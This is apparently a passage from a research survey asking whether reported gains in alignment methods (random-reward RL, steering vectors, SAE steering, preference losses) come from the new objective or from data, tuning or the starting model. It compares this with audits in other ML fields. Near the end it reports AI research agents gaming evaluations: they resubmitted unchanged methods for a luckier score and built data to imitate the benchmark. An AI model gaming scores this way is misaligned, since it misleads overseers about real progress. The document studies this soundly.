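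Mao and colleagues then separated the effect of the model from the effect of its training examples. They collected responses from two versions of the model, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in mid-training, assigned the responses random rewards, and trained each version on both sets of responses. Each row below summarises 16 runs.

| Source of responses | Model trained | Start | Mean gain | Best final score |
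|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The model from mid-training gained more than the other model from the same responses and rewards, so the quality of the responses can't fully explain the gains. The responses also mattered, since both models gained more on average from the mid-training set. The 80.0% overstates the effect of random rewards because it comes from the best of 16 runs, chosen by test score, and that choice adds information about correctness that random rewards lack. The average gain in that group was only 4.5 points.

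In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. A model that scored 20.5% before training reached as much as 68.5% when the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. No training prompt contained a solvable problem, so the gains must have come from abilities the model already had, which may have included following the requested format.

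These results show that random rewards can produce gains without contamination, at least on simple problems. Contamination may still have contributed to the Qwen results on MATH-500, where the leak test is hard to dismiss and the template also lowered the baseline. *Mirage or Method?* also links such unexpected results to whether the starting model can already solve the target problems when allowed several attempts.

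### What carries over to alignment

Longer responses win more than half of the comparisons in preference data, so a reward for length contains some information about what people chose. If training on that reward produces as much gain as training on a learned reward, the learned reward may have captured little beyond length. A random reward, by contrast, contains no information about the answer, so any reliable gain has to come from the starting model, the prompts or the training algorithm.

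Responses often grow longer when a model is trained with a program that checks maths answers, even though the program doesn't reward length. Liu and colleagues trace part of this growth to GRPO's loss, which divides each response's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 2,000 tokens therefore gets half the penalty per token of one with 1,000. When they removed this division and the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy did not drop. This improvement came from changing the objective, whereas Singhal and colleagues succeeded on Stack by rebalancing the preference pairs.

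The warning about starting models and prompts applies to alignment too. If a chat model already knows how to refuse harmful requests or admit uncertainty, a small amount of training or a different system prompt may bring that behaviour out, and researchers could mistakenly credit a new reward. But the random-reward experiments mostly measured maths accuracy, so they can't show how large this effect is for honesty or harmlessness. The effect is harder to measure for these traits than for maths because there is usually no answer key, and a judge that shares the reward model's biases can make a biased reward look correct.

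## Do steering results depend on the method or on the examples used to build it?

Steering results depend on both the method and the examples, and the case for crediting the objective is stronger here than for probes or reward models. Different methods of finding a steering vector have scored from 0.03 to 0.54, out of a maximum of 2, when using the same pool of examples. Changing the format of the prompts used to build a vector hardly affects how well it steers on average. Results also depend heavily on which behaviour or concept researchers try to steer, which probably explains part of a recent dispute about sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

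### From examples to a direction

A common recipe, contrastive activation addition (CAA), uses contrast pairs much like those in CCS. Researchers take a question with two possible answers, labelled A and B, one of which shows the target behaviour. They append each letter in turn and record the model's activation at that letter. If $y_i^+$ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and $y_i^-$ is the other letter, the steering vector is the difference in means

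$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\big]$$

where $a$ is the activation at a chosen layer and $x_i$ is the question. Researchers randomise which letter goes with the behaviour, because otherwise $v$ could simply encode the difference between "A" and "B".

An SAE needs no contrast pairs, because it learns its dictionary from unlabelled activations. Researchers usually find a feature, such as one for baseball, by searching labels that a language model wrote after reading texts that activated each feature.

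They can then add the feature's direction $d_f$ to the activations, as with any steering vector, or clamp the feature, which means fixing its value at some $\alpha$. Clamping takes several steps: encode the activation $h$ as feature values, replace the chosen feature's value $z_f$ with $\alpha$, decode, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything except the chosen feature cancels, leaving

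$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

Clamping is also a form of addition, but it adds less when the feature is already active. In a benchmark, the feature's label determines both which direction researchers try and what the judge looks for in the output.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning. They used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts were SAE feature labels published on the website Neuronpedia. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included the concept, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses to other instructions.

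Each method was tested by steering the model while it answered everyday instructions. A language model gave each answer three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero gives zero. For each concept, five instructions were used to choose among 14 steering strengths and another five to measure the result. The table shows averages over the four layers. Detection is the AUROC for recognising text that contains the concept.

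| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuned edits to activations) | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuned additions to weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
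| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.912 |

Prompting scored highest overall, even though it had no steering strength to tune. Its lead comes entirely from the 9B model, where it scored about 1.07. On the 2B model, it was level with LoReFT.

The rows for ReFT-r1, difference in means and the linear probe are the best evidence about objectives. Each method derives a single direction from the same examples, and the three directions detect concepts equally well, but their steering scores are 0.543, 0.239 and 0.098, respectively. Evidently, a direction can separate texts well without changing what the model writes. Marks and Tegmark saw a milder version of this with truth directions. ReFT-r1 trains its vector to make the desired responses more likely while the vector is active, which is much closer to the goal of steering than separating texts is.

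That loss isn't enough by itself, though. The supervised steering vector in the last row is also trained on the probability of the desired responses, and it barely worked. ReFT-r1 also keeps its vector at a fixed length and, during training, scales the push by how strongly the concept is already present. Its results therefore come from the loss and the form of the intervention together.

The examples may also have hurt difference in means. The responses with the concept came from GPT-4o-mini and the others from Gemma, and the two groups answered different instructions, often in different genres. The difference between their means therefore reflects the change of model and subject as well as the concept. ReFT-r1 doesn't subtract one group from the other, so this mismatch should hurt it less. AxBench doesn't test difference in means on pairs of responses from the same model to the same instruction,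 which would show how much of the method's deficit comes from the data.

### Can better labels rescue sparse autoencoders?

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels were at least partly to blame for the SAE results, since automatic labelling tends to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced those labels with tags that people gave their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on a sports question.

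Their pipeline treats each SAE feature as a simple classifier that predicts a tag when the feature is active on a large enough share of a post's tokens. It then finds the tag each feature predicts best, using a version of the F1 score that penalizes false alarms. With their settings, if 1% of posts have a tag, a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. The pipeline keeps a match only if the tag appears on at least 50 posts, the feature passes a test of its influence on the model's output, and the match is among the 50 best for its forum.

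For several forums, the clamped features on Gemma 2 9B came close to LoRA's AxBench score of about 0.6. In the original benchmark, SAE features had scored between 0.14 and 0.19 on the same model. Prompting still scored higher. The improvement also appeared at a layer that Jørgensen and Hansen hadn't used to choose the pipeline's settings, but they didn't manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

The new pipeline changed the labels, the selection of features and concepts, the tuning and the use of clamping, so any of these could explain the gain. Clamping is unlikely to, because Wu and colleagues had already tried it and it averaged 0.088, about half the score for addition.

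Tuning the steering strength doesn't explain much either. The AxBench paper describes choosing the best strength separately for every concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features. They also chose a strength for each feature, but used 20 instructions per feature instead of ten, which makes the choice more reliable. When they tested 100 random features with the original Neuronpedia labels, the results were largely consistent with AxBench's.

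Part of the gain comes from selecting features that steer well, regardless of their labels. When Jørgensen and Hansen restored the original Neuronpedia labels to the features their pipeline had selected, those features still steered better than random features with Neuronpedia labels. This held even without the filter for influence on the output.

The new concepts also seem to be easier. Prompting improved on them too, and better features can't explain that improvement because prompting doesn't use an SAE. A tag like "baseball" is simpler to write about, and to judge, than a Neuronpedia label like "error messages related to system calls and file operations". But easier concepts can't fully explain SAE steering's improvement, because it caught up with prompting on the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears. With random features and the old labels, it had been clearly behind.

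The comparison with LoRA is hard to interpret because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train LoRA on the new ones. If LoRA improved on the new concepts as prompting did, SAEs would fall behind again. Their experiments are good evidence that some SAE features steer much better than one would expect from AxBench's averages. To show that SAEs rival fine-tuning, they would have to run both on the same concepts.

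The AxBench result for features chosen with the training examples supports the same conclusion. Choosing features by how well they detected each concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. Jørgensen and Hansen also matched features to concepts by detection, but they could drop any concept without a good match, whereas AxBench required a feature for all 500 concepts.

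Some uncertainty about the labels comes from the judge. Jørgensen and Hansen found outputs that the judge marked as missing the concept even though they contained something very close to it. For example, steering with a feature labeled "training" filled an answer with the word "hypertrophy" (muscle growth), and the judge gave it a zero for the concept. Because the overall score is a harmonic mean, a slightly wrong label can reduce it to zero.

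### Some behaviours resist steering

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) kept the method fixed and varied the behaviour. They built CAA vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets about personality, sycophancy, truthfulness and AI risk, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each vector, they measured how much the model's preference for the target answer rose as they increased the steering strength.

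The effect of steering varied widely between datasets. In several, it pushed the model in the wrong direction on almost half of the inputs, which an average over all inputs would hide. Datasets that were easy to steer in one of the two models also tended to be easy to steer in the other, so Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

The multiple-choice format also affected steering. On some datasets, the vector worked much better when the target answer was A, and on others when it was B, even though each letter was the target equally often in the training data. Balancing the examples therefore doesn't remove this bias. Tan and colleagues suspect that some vectors encode incidental features, such as the answer letter, instead of the intended behaviour.

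Some datasets could steer poorly because the prompt template was badly chosen. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 datasets of the same kind and Llama 2 7B Chat. They extracted vectors using seven prompt types, which differed in whether they included the answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested all the vectors in the same format.

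No prompt type clearly beat the others. Every type steered in the right direction on average, but each also moved between 29% and 43% of inputs the wrong way. For individual datasets, that share ranged from 3% to 50%. Yet the vectors from different prompt types were often very different, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 (almost perpendicular) to 0.86.

It may seem odd that two nearly perpendicular vectors can steer equally well, but a simple model shows how. Suppose that only the part of a vector along some direction $g$ affects the answer. Let two vectors be $v_1 = g + u_1$ and $v_2 = g + u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are equally long and at right angles to $g$ and to each other. Both have the same effect, and their cosine similarity is

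$$\frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{|v_1|\,|v_2|} = \frac{|g|^2}{|g|^2 + |u|^2}$$

where $|u|$ is the length they share. A similarity of 0.07 means that the useful part makes up 7% of each vector's squared length. The rest could reflect the prompt type, for instance whether the activation comes from the answer letter or from the position just before it.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer follow-up, found that the success of different prompt types was highly correlated across datasets, often with correlations above 0.8. Across individual inputs, the correlations were much more mixed, and some were negative. Vectors built from two prompt types can therefore have the same average effect while helping and harming different inputs.

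This is good evidence that the template is not the main reason some datasets steer poorly. It is weaker evidence that the behaviours themselves are hard to steer, because all seven prompt types used the same questions. Ambiguous or badly written questions will produce a poor vector in any format, and Tan and colleagues mention low-quality data as a possible explanation. Two separately written datasets for each behaviour would help show whether the behaviour is hard to steer or the questions are bad.

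### Predicting failure from the activations

Braun looked for properties of the training activations that predict whether steering will work. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final steering vector. Another is how well the two groups of activations separate along that vector:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

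Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of the two groups along the vector, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. Higher values of either measure correlated with larger steering effects and fewer inputs on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

When the differences point in many directions, they partly cancel when researchers average them into a steering vector. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine similarity to the steering vector would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable ones.

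Braun warns that the correlations don't establish a cause, and the prompt comparison is a specific reason to doubt one. Adding instructions to the prompts made the differences agree so closely that ten pairs were nearly enough to determine the vector, but it didn't improve steering. The instructions themselves may have created the agreement, since every pair in a dataset contrasted the same two instructions. If so, high agreement is useful for predicting steering success only when the pairs have no irrelevant difference in common.

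Braun concludes that better training data can't fix the unreliable behaviours and that these behaviours need more flexible interventions than a constant vector. The experiments don't fully support this conclusion, because they used a single model and changed the format of the data but not its content.

### Different methods at a fixed strength

In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept the datasets fixed and changed the method. They compared CAA with inference-time intervention (ITI), which also uses linear directions from inside the model, and with two methods based on principal components. Each method had to use a single steering strength throughout, chosen on separate data. The table shows how often some of the models picked the target answer.

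| Method | Hallucination, Llama 2 7B Chat | Hallucination, Qwen 2.5 7B | Refusal, Llama 2 7B Chat | Refusal, Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58% | 52% | 66% | 32% |
| CAA | 84% | 56% | 78% | 54% |
| ITI | 88% | 52% | 82% | 74% |
| PCA | 28% | 50% | 62% | 42% |
| PCA of embeddings | 28% | 54% | 60% | 44% |

The choice of method changed Llama's accuracy on the hallucination task by 60 points, but no method had much effect on Qwen's. Every accuracy is a multiple of 2%, which suggests tests of 50 questions and an error of about 7 points, so the small differences mean little. The 28% scores are far enough below the baseline that the vectors may have pointed in the opposite direction to the one intended, since the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

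Ding and colleagues then changed the prompts without adjusting the steering strength. A new template or an assigned role sometimes weakened steering and sometimes strengthened it. With CAA on Llama 2 7B Chat, a new template lowered the average probability of the target answer from 0.78 to 0.72 on hallucination, but raised it from 0.77 to 0.79 on refusal. Steering is therefore more sensitive to the user's prompt than Braun and colleagues' results might suggest, since they varied prompts only when building the vectors.

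The largest drops came from encoding the questions in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The probabilities fell to between 0.46 and 0.51, about what guessing between two answers would give, so the models may have been unable to read the questions.

The benchmark also sets pass marks for control, for preserving general abilities and for robustness to changed prompts. Among eight combinations of model and method on refusal, none passed on control, and only CAA on Gemma 7B passed on both of the other measures. CAA preserved general abilities on all four models and ITI on none, although ITI often steered more strongly.

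### Training the vector on preferences

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the AxBench group, reports the clearest gain from a new objective. It introduced reference-free preference steering (RePS), which trains a steering vector on preference pairs, where the preferred response includes the concept and the other doesn't. AxBench's data had no such pairs, so the team took each instruction that already had a response with the concept and generated an ordinary response to it, giving 72 pairs per concept.

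They compared RePS with two older objectives. One is the language-modelling loss, which makes the response with the concept more likely. The other, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), is a version of DPO for steering vectors. Let $p_v$ be a response's probability with steering and $p$ its probability without, let $y^c$ be the response with the concept and $y$ the ordinary one, and let $\ell_v$ be the average log probability per token with steering. At full positive strength, the two preference losses are

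$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{BiPO}} &= -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_v(y^c)}{p(y^c)} - \log\frac{p_v(y)}{p(y)}\right]\right)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{RePS}} &= -\log\sigma\big(\beta^{+}\,\ell_v(y^c) - \ell_v(y)\big), \qquad \beta^{+} = \max\{\log p(y) - \log p(y^c),\, 1\}
\end{aligned}$$

BiPO also trains with negative steering strengths, where the preference reverses. RePS handles the reversed preference with a second term, which removes the vector's direction from the activations and trains the model to prefer the ordinary response.

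BiPO's training push can fade while the model still prefers the answer it is being steered away from, and this matters more in steering than in ordinary preference training. For example, an unsteered model would hardly ever mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. Suppose the log probability of the ordinary answer is 40 higher than that of the answer with the bridge, and steering has cut this gap to 10. The model still strongly prefers the ordinary answer, but with $\beta = 0.1$ the number inside $\sigma$ is already 3, and BiPO's push has dropped to 5% of its maximum. HyPO addresses the same problem in DPO, where it affects only some pairs, but in steering it should affect nearly all of them.

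Despite its name, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS) uses the unsteered model to set $\beta^+$, though it doesn't measure progress from that model. In this example $\beta^+$ is 40, so raising the average log probability of the bridge answer counts 40 times as much as lowering the ordinary answer's.

RePS beat both older objectives on four Gemma models, from 2B to 27B parameters, whether the intervention was a single vector, LoRA or a low-rank edit to the activations. It substantially narrowed the gap with prompting but didn't close it. When the goal was to suppress a concept, RePS matched the language-modelling loss on the Gemma 2 models and beat it on the larger Gemma 3 ones. It also withstood jailbreak prompts that defeated an instruction to avoid the concept.

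Wu and colleagues found that training was much more stable when they varied the steering strength, and they did so for both RePS and the language-modelling loss. This makes the comparison fairer than many. But the language-modelling loss uses only responses that contain the concept, while RePS also uses ordinary responses, so some of RePS's lead could come from the added data.

BiPO also trains on both responses, so the new data can't explain why RePS beat it. This is good evidence that the new objective helped, although RePS changes several parts of the loss at once. BiPO also ran with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1, while Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO worked best on chat data with values as low as 0.003. In the bridge example, a value that low would keep BiPO's push at 48% of its maximum, so tuning $\beta$ might close some of the gap.

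## How often has credit moved from the objective to something else?

No one seems to have published a systematic count of how often the objective produced the reported gain across a defined set of alignment methods. Among the 21 claims in the tally below, most or all of the credit moved away from the objective in six cases, and part of it did in eight. Credit stayed with the objective in two cases and returned to it in one, and four remain untested. The 21 claims are a convenience sample, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how often new objectives fail in general.

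### What the replication studies count

Reproduction studies do start from a defined set of papers, but they test whether someone can get the published numbers again. *RECLAIM* (2026) had AI agents try this on machine learning papers. The strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and model weights, 27% when it had to train the model itself, and 12% when it had to write the code. A sustained replication effort from 2019 reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the original code.

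A result can be reproducible even if the explanation for it is wrong. Rerunning ORPO and Zephyr exactly as published should give ORPO the same small lead, because the rerun would use the same cleaner training pairs for ORPO. A failed reproduction by an AI agent is also hard to interpret, since the agent may have made a mistake. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), which builds 310 figure-replication tasks from 100 papers, cites evidence that frontier agents are good at engineering but struggle with many scientific aspects of replication.

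Alignment has few replications of any kind. Second Look Research ran a summer fellowship for replicating AI safety experiments, but most of the reruns it proposes test properties of models, such as whether hints sway their written reasoning, rather than gains from training methods. *zroe1's Shortform* describes a paper with over 100 upvotes on the forum LessWrong whose good statistics depended on a very specific evaluation setup, but the post doesn't name the paper, so it can't be counted. *AblationBench* tests how well people and models plan ablations, not how many papers report them.

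### Rules for a tally

The unit of counting is one claim that a loss or reward beats one alternative, either an older objective or the model before training, on one kind of task. The count excludes methods whose novelty isn't an objective, such as SAE probes. The unit is somewhat arbitrary. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* concludes that much of the apparent variety in preference optimization comes from rephrasing a small set of objectives, so a stricter count might merge some of the rows.

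Each claim gets one of five outcomes:

- Moved: a control without the new objective reproduces at least three quarters of the advantage.
- Divided: the control reproduces between one quarter and three quarters, the tests disagree, or the gain needs both the objective and something else.
- Stayed: the control reproduces less than one quarter.
- Moved back: a later experiment restored credit that a re-analysis had taken away.
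- Untested: no published run separates the objective from its main rival.

If there are several controls, the rating is based on the best one. The evidence is strong if one team changed only the part in question, the effect is well outside the noise, and it holds for more than one model. It is medium if two of these are true and weak otherwise. Where the gain is still credited to the objective, the rival cause is the one the experiment held fixed or ruled out.

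| Claimed advantage | Outcome | Rival cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS over zero-shot answers | Divided | Data, preprocessing | Medium |
| CCS over zero-shot answers, misleading prompts | Moved | Data | Medium |
| Consistency objectives over the top principal component | Moved back | Data | Medium |
| LDL-Reward over Bradley-Terry | Moved | Choice of benchmark | Weak |
| Scaled over regular Bradley-Terry | Divided | Data | Weak |
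| Generative over scoring reward models, maths | Untested | Computation | – |
| Direct comparison over Bradley-Terry, robot videos | Untested | Architecture | – |
| ORPO over DPO | Moved | Data | Medium |
| DPO over its starting model | Divided | Data | Medium |
| PPO over DPO | Untested | Data | – |
| GRPO over offline DPO | Moved | Data | Medium |
| SimPO over DPO | Divided | Tuning | Medium |
| SimPO over IPO | Divided | Tuning | Medium |
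| HyPO over DPO | Divided | Starting model | Medium |
| Pairwise over pointwise losses | Stayed | Tuning | Strong |
| PPO with a learned reward over SFT | Moved | Answer length | Medium |
| Reward for correct answers over no training, Qwen maths | Divided | Template | Medium |
| Reward for the most common answer over no training, Qwen maths | Moved | Starting model | Medium |
| ReFT-r1 over difference in means | Divided | Form of the intervention | Medium |
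| RePS over BiPO | Stayed | Data | Medium |
| RePS over the language-modelling loss | Untested | Data | – |

Only one row has strong evidence, and it favours the objective.

In the 14 cases where the objective lost some or all of its credit, the main alternative explanation was data in six, tuning in two, the starting model in two (including HyPO's stronger reference copy) and the prompt template in one. The other three involve answer length, the choice of benchmark and the form of a steering intervention. Preprocessing appears only once, alongside CCS's contrast pairs. "Data" covers different things, from the wording of contrast pairs to cleaner labels to responses the model has just written. When a gain is credited to data, a developer still has to find out which of these to copy.

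Data explains more of the corrections in the table than tuning does, but that depends on how one counts them. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned seven successors of DPO and concluded that every one performed similarly to DPO or worse. The table compares only two of the seven, SimPO and ORPO, with DPO. If the other five had their own rows, tuning would explain seven corrections and data six.

The number of claims that count as moved also depends on the threshold. A reward for length reproduced 75% of the learned reward's gain on one dataset, online DPO closed 76% of GRPO's lead on Arena-Hard, and rewarding answers by coin flip produced 79% of the gain from rewarding the most common answer. With a threshold of four fifths, these three claims would count as divided, and only three others would still count as moved.

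### Why the tally is not a rate

Researchers re-examine famous methods much more often than obscure ones. DPO appears in six of the 21 rows, either as the challenger or as the method to beat. Researchers will probably never compare a rarely used loss with a tuned baseline, whether or not the loss deserves its credit.

Publication is also selective, because a re-analysis that overturns a well-known result usually makes a more interesting paper than one that confirms it. Suppose credit belongs elsewhere for 20 of 100 new objectives, and researchers publish half of the re-analyses in which credit moves but only a tenth of those in which it stays. Readers would then see ten papers in which credit moved and eight in which it stayed, an apparent rate of 56% when the true rate is 20%.

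The bias could also run the other way. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that mainstream AI offers weak incentives to break published results, so findings that survive a cursory review tend to become accepted. If few people look for mistakes, much undeserved credit will go uncorrected. Second Look Research similarly argues that reruns are rare because they have little chance of becoming full publications, so the most talented researchers choose other work. The group estimates that most of its proposed reruns would cost under $5,000 each in computing, so that cost isn't the main obstacle. Writing up the results sometimes took the group's fellows longer than the engineering.

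A single audit can also dominate the count. Li compared 19 losses with DPO, and giving each one a row would nearly double the table based on one small model, one maths dataset and mostly untuned settings. The share of untested claims is even less meaningful, because adding more papers that lack the right comparison would raise it.

### Audits that began with a list

Researchers in other areas of machine learning have run audits that avoid some of these problems by choosing the methods before seeing the results.

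Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared seven losses for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network creates images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They used similar networks throughout, tried 100 random settings per loss on each of four datasets, and retrained the best version 50 times. With enough tuning, most losses reached similar scores. Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any consistently beat the non-saturating loss from the original GAN paper.

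That conclusion may slightly undersell the Wasserstein loss, one of the newer ones. The scores measure the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. The Wasserstein loss scored lower than the non-saturating loss on all four datasets: 6.7 against 6.8, 21.5 against 26.5, 55.2 against 58.5, and 41.3 against 55.0. The 0.1-point lead amounts to a tie, but the leads of 5.0 and 13.7 are well outside the variation between runs. But Lucic and colleagues found that the Wasserstein loss was more sensitive when they reused a range of settings from another dataset, so its advantage depends on how thoroughly a developer can search for settings.

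Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched the proceedings of four conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed neural networks for recommender systems, which predict what a user will want next. They could reproduce seven. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, were tuned with a search over 35 settings and often beat six of those seven. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. In one case, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for a neural network with a memory component.

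*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) extended an earlier audit to six conference series and more baselines. It identified 26 papers and could reproduce 12. Simple, older methods such as nearest neighbours outperformed eight of the 12, and with established linear models added to the comparison, 11 were outperformed. The remaining neural method was clearly better on only one dataset.

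The failure rate could be anywhere from 42% (11 of 26 papers), if all 14 papers that the team couldn't reproduce would have held up, to 96% (25 of 26), if none would have. These audits also compared whole systems, so they show that the reported progress came largely from weak baselines but provide little evidence about loss functions in particular.

Metric learning is more similar to alignment. It trains a network to place similar images near each other, and its oldest standard loss, the contrastive loss, learns from pairs. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested 13 losses and one combination of a loss with a rule for choosing pairs. They used the same network for every method and searched 50 settings for each, scoring them on separate validation data. Published papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, which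 dates from 2006. Under these equal conditions, accuracy was roughly flat across methods from 2006 to 2019.

The audit covers 12 methods newer than the classic contrastive and triplet losses. On a dataset of bird photos, none beat the contrastive loss at ranking a matching image first. On cars, eight beat it, the best by 3.7 percentage points. On products from online shops, nine beat it, the best by 3.1 points. The newer losses therefore deserve some credit on two of the three datasets, though far less than their papers claimed.

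Musgrave and colleagues also traced where the inflated gains came from, and several causes had piled up:

- Data: an influential 2016 implementation of the old losses used only half as many pairs as there were images in a batch. With 32 images, that is 16 of the 496 possible pairs.
- Tuning: the same implementation set the margin of the triplet loss to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Later papers mostly copied the resulting low scores and didn't rerun the baselines. Most papers also chose their own settings using the test set.
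- Starting model: a widely cited 2017 paper used a network called ResNet50 and compared it with methods that used GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 already scored 48.7% on the bird photos and GoogleNet 41.1%.

PPO has had a similar audit, though on simulated robots rather than language models. PPO refined trust region policy optimization (TRPO), and many researchers credited its improvement to the clipping in its objective. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found nine further changes in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely described or left out. Four of them are preprocessing steps: scaling and clipping the rewards, and normalising and clipping the robot's observations.

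They tested four of the nine changes in all 16 combinations, tuning the learning rate each time and using five random seeds. Reward scaling, the initial weights and a learning rate that falls during training all had significant effects. The fourth change, which clips the loss for PPO's estimate of future reward, was the only one of the four that altered a loss, and they don't list it among the changes necessary for the best results.

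Engstrom and colleagues then tested both algorithms with and without these changes, which affected performance much more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises the result more bluntly, stating that PPO without clipping performs indistinguishably from full PPO and that TRPO with the same additions matches it. The survey also cites a later study of 250,000 trained agents, in which observation normalisation, initial weights and the learning rate schedule accounted for most of the variation.

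| Audit | What it covered | What it found | Main rival causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucic and colleagues, GANs | 7 losses, 4 datasets | None consistently beat the non-saturating loss | Tuning |
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, recommenders | 18 papers, 7 reproducible | Simple methods often beat 6 of 7 | Weak baselines |
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, extended audit | 26 papers, 12 reproducible | Simple methods could beat 11 of 12 | Weak baselines |
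| Musgrave and colleagues, metric learning | 13 losses and 1 combination, 3 datasets | Roughly flat trend since 2006 | Tuning, starting model, data |
| Engstrom and colleagues, PPO | 1 method, 9 code changes | The changes mattered more than the algorithm | Preprocessing, initial weights, tuning |

The PPO study counts code changes rather than methods, so it is a single, very thorough case. The other studies suggest that most of the reported progress shrinks a great deal when researchers compare a list of methods with tuned baselines. Applying their failure rates to alignment would be rash, because researchers probably chose to audit these fields after suspecting a problem, and because the methods, datasets and standards of proof differ from those in alignment.

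Data plays a smaller part in these audits than in the alignment tally, probably because researchers in those fields train on the same few benchmark datasets. Alignment researchers often build their own training examples, so the data can differ more between a new method and its baseline.

### Why objectives get the credit

Lipton and Steinhardt blame misplaced credit on reviewers' taste for technical novelty. Gains often come from preprocessing, tuning or a clever way of posing the problem, but a new model or a page of mathematics looks more like a contribution. Lipton recalls that, early in his PhD, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations. The colleague was describing how reviewing works, not endorsing it. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers ask whether they would have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job. A paper that reports one simple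 idea that works and two that don't is more informative than one that combines all three and reports the same improvement, but the combination may look more impressive.

Emmons has made a similar complaint about CCS. He thinks academic researchers undervalue contributions like contrast pairs relative to new loss functions, even though in his experience such details often decide whether a method works.

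There is little evidence on how reviewers behave. Lipton and Steinhardt call their account of the causes speculation. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* describes reviewers more favourably, saying that they ask for ablations to tell a new idea from a repackaged one and that a clean ablation is among the best ways to earn their trust. Neither work measures how reviewers score papers. A better test would be to give reviewers two versions of the same paper with identical results, one crediting the gain to a new loss and the other to a new dataset.

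Both accounts could be right. An ablation usually removes a named part of the method, and the instructions in *AblationBench* asked participants to attribute performance to a method's "major components". Few people would count the baseline's learning rate or the wording of a prompt as one of these, so a paper can satisfy a careful reviewer and still attribute its gains to the wrong cause.

I suspect convenience matters as much as reviewing. An objective fits on one line, has a name and works with any dataset of the right form, while a careful set of examples takes pages to describe and may be useless for the next task. Someone who wants to build on a paper will naturally reuse the objective.

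AI agents that do alignment research don't have to impress reviewers, and in Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* they mostly refined methods that the research literature already favoured. One winning solution consisted of just over 2,000 training examples, built from simple templates or public datasets. But removing the reward for novelty doesn't guarantee that credit goes to the real source of a gain. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, or built training data to imitate the benchmark. An agent that optimises a score also has an incentive to produce gains that don't come from a better method.

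### When the objective inspires the data

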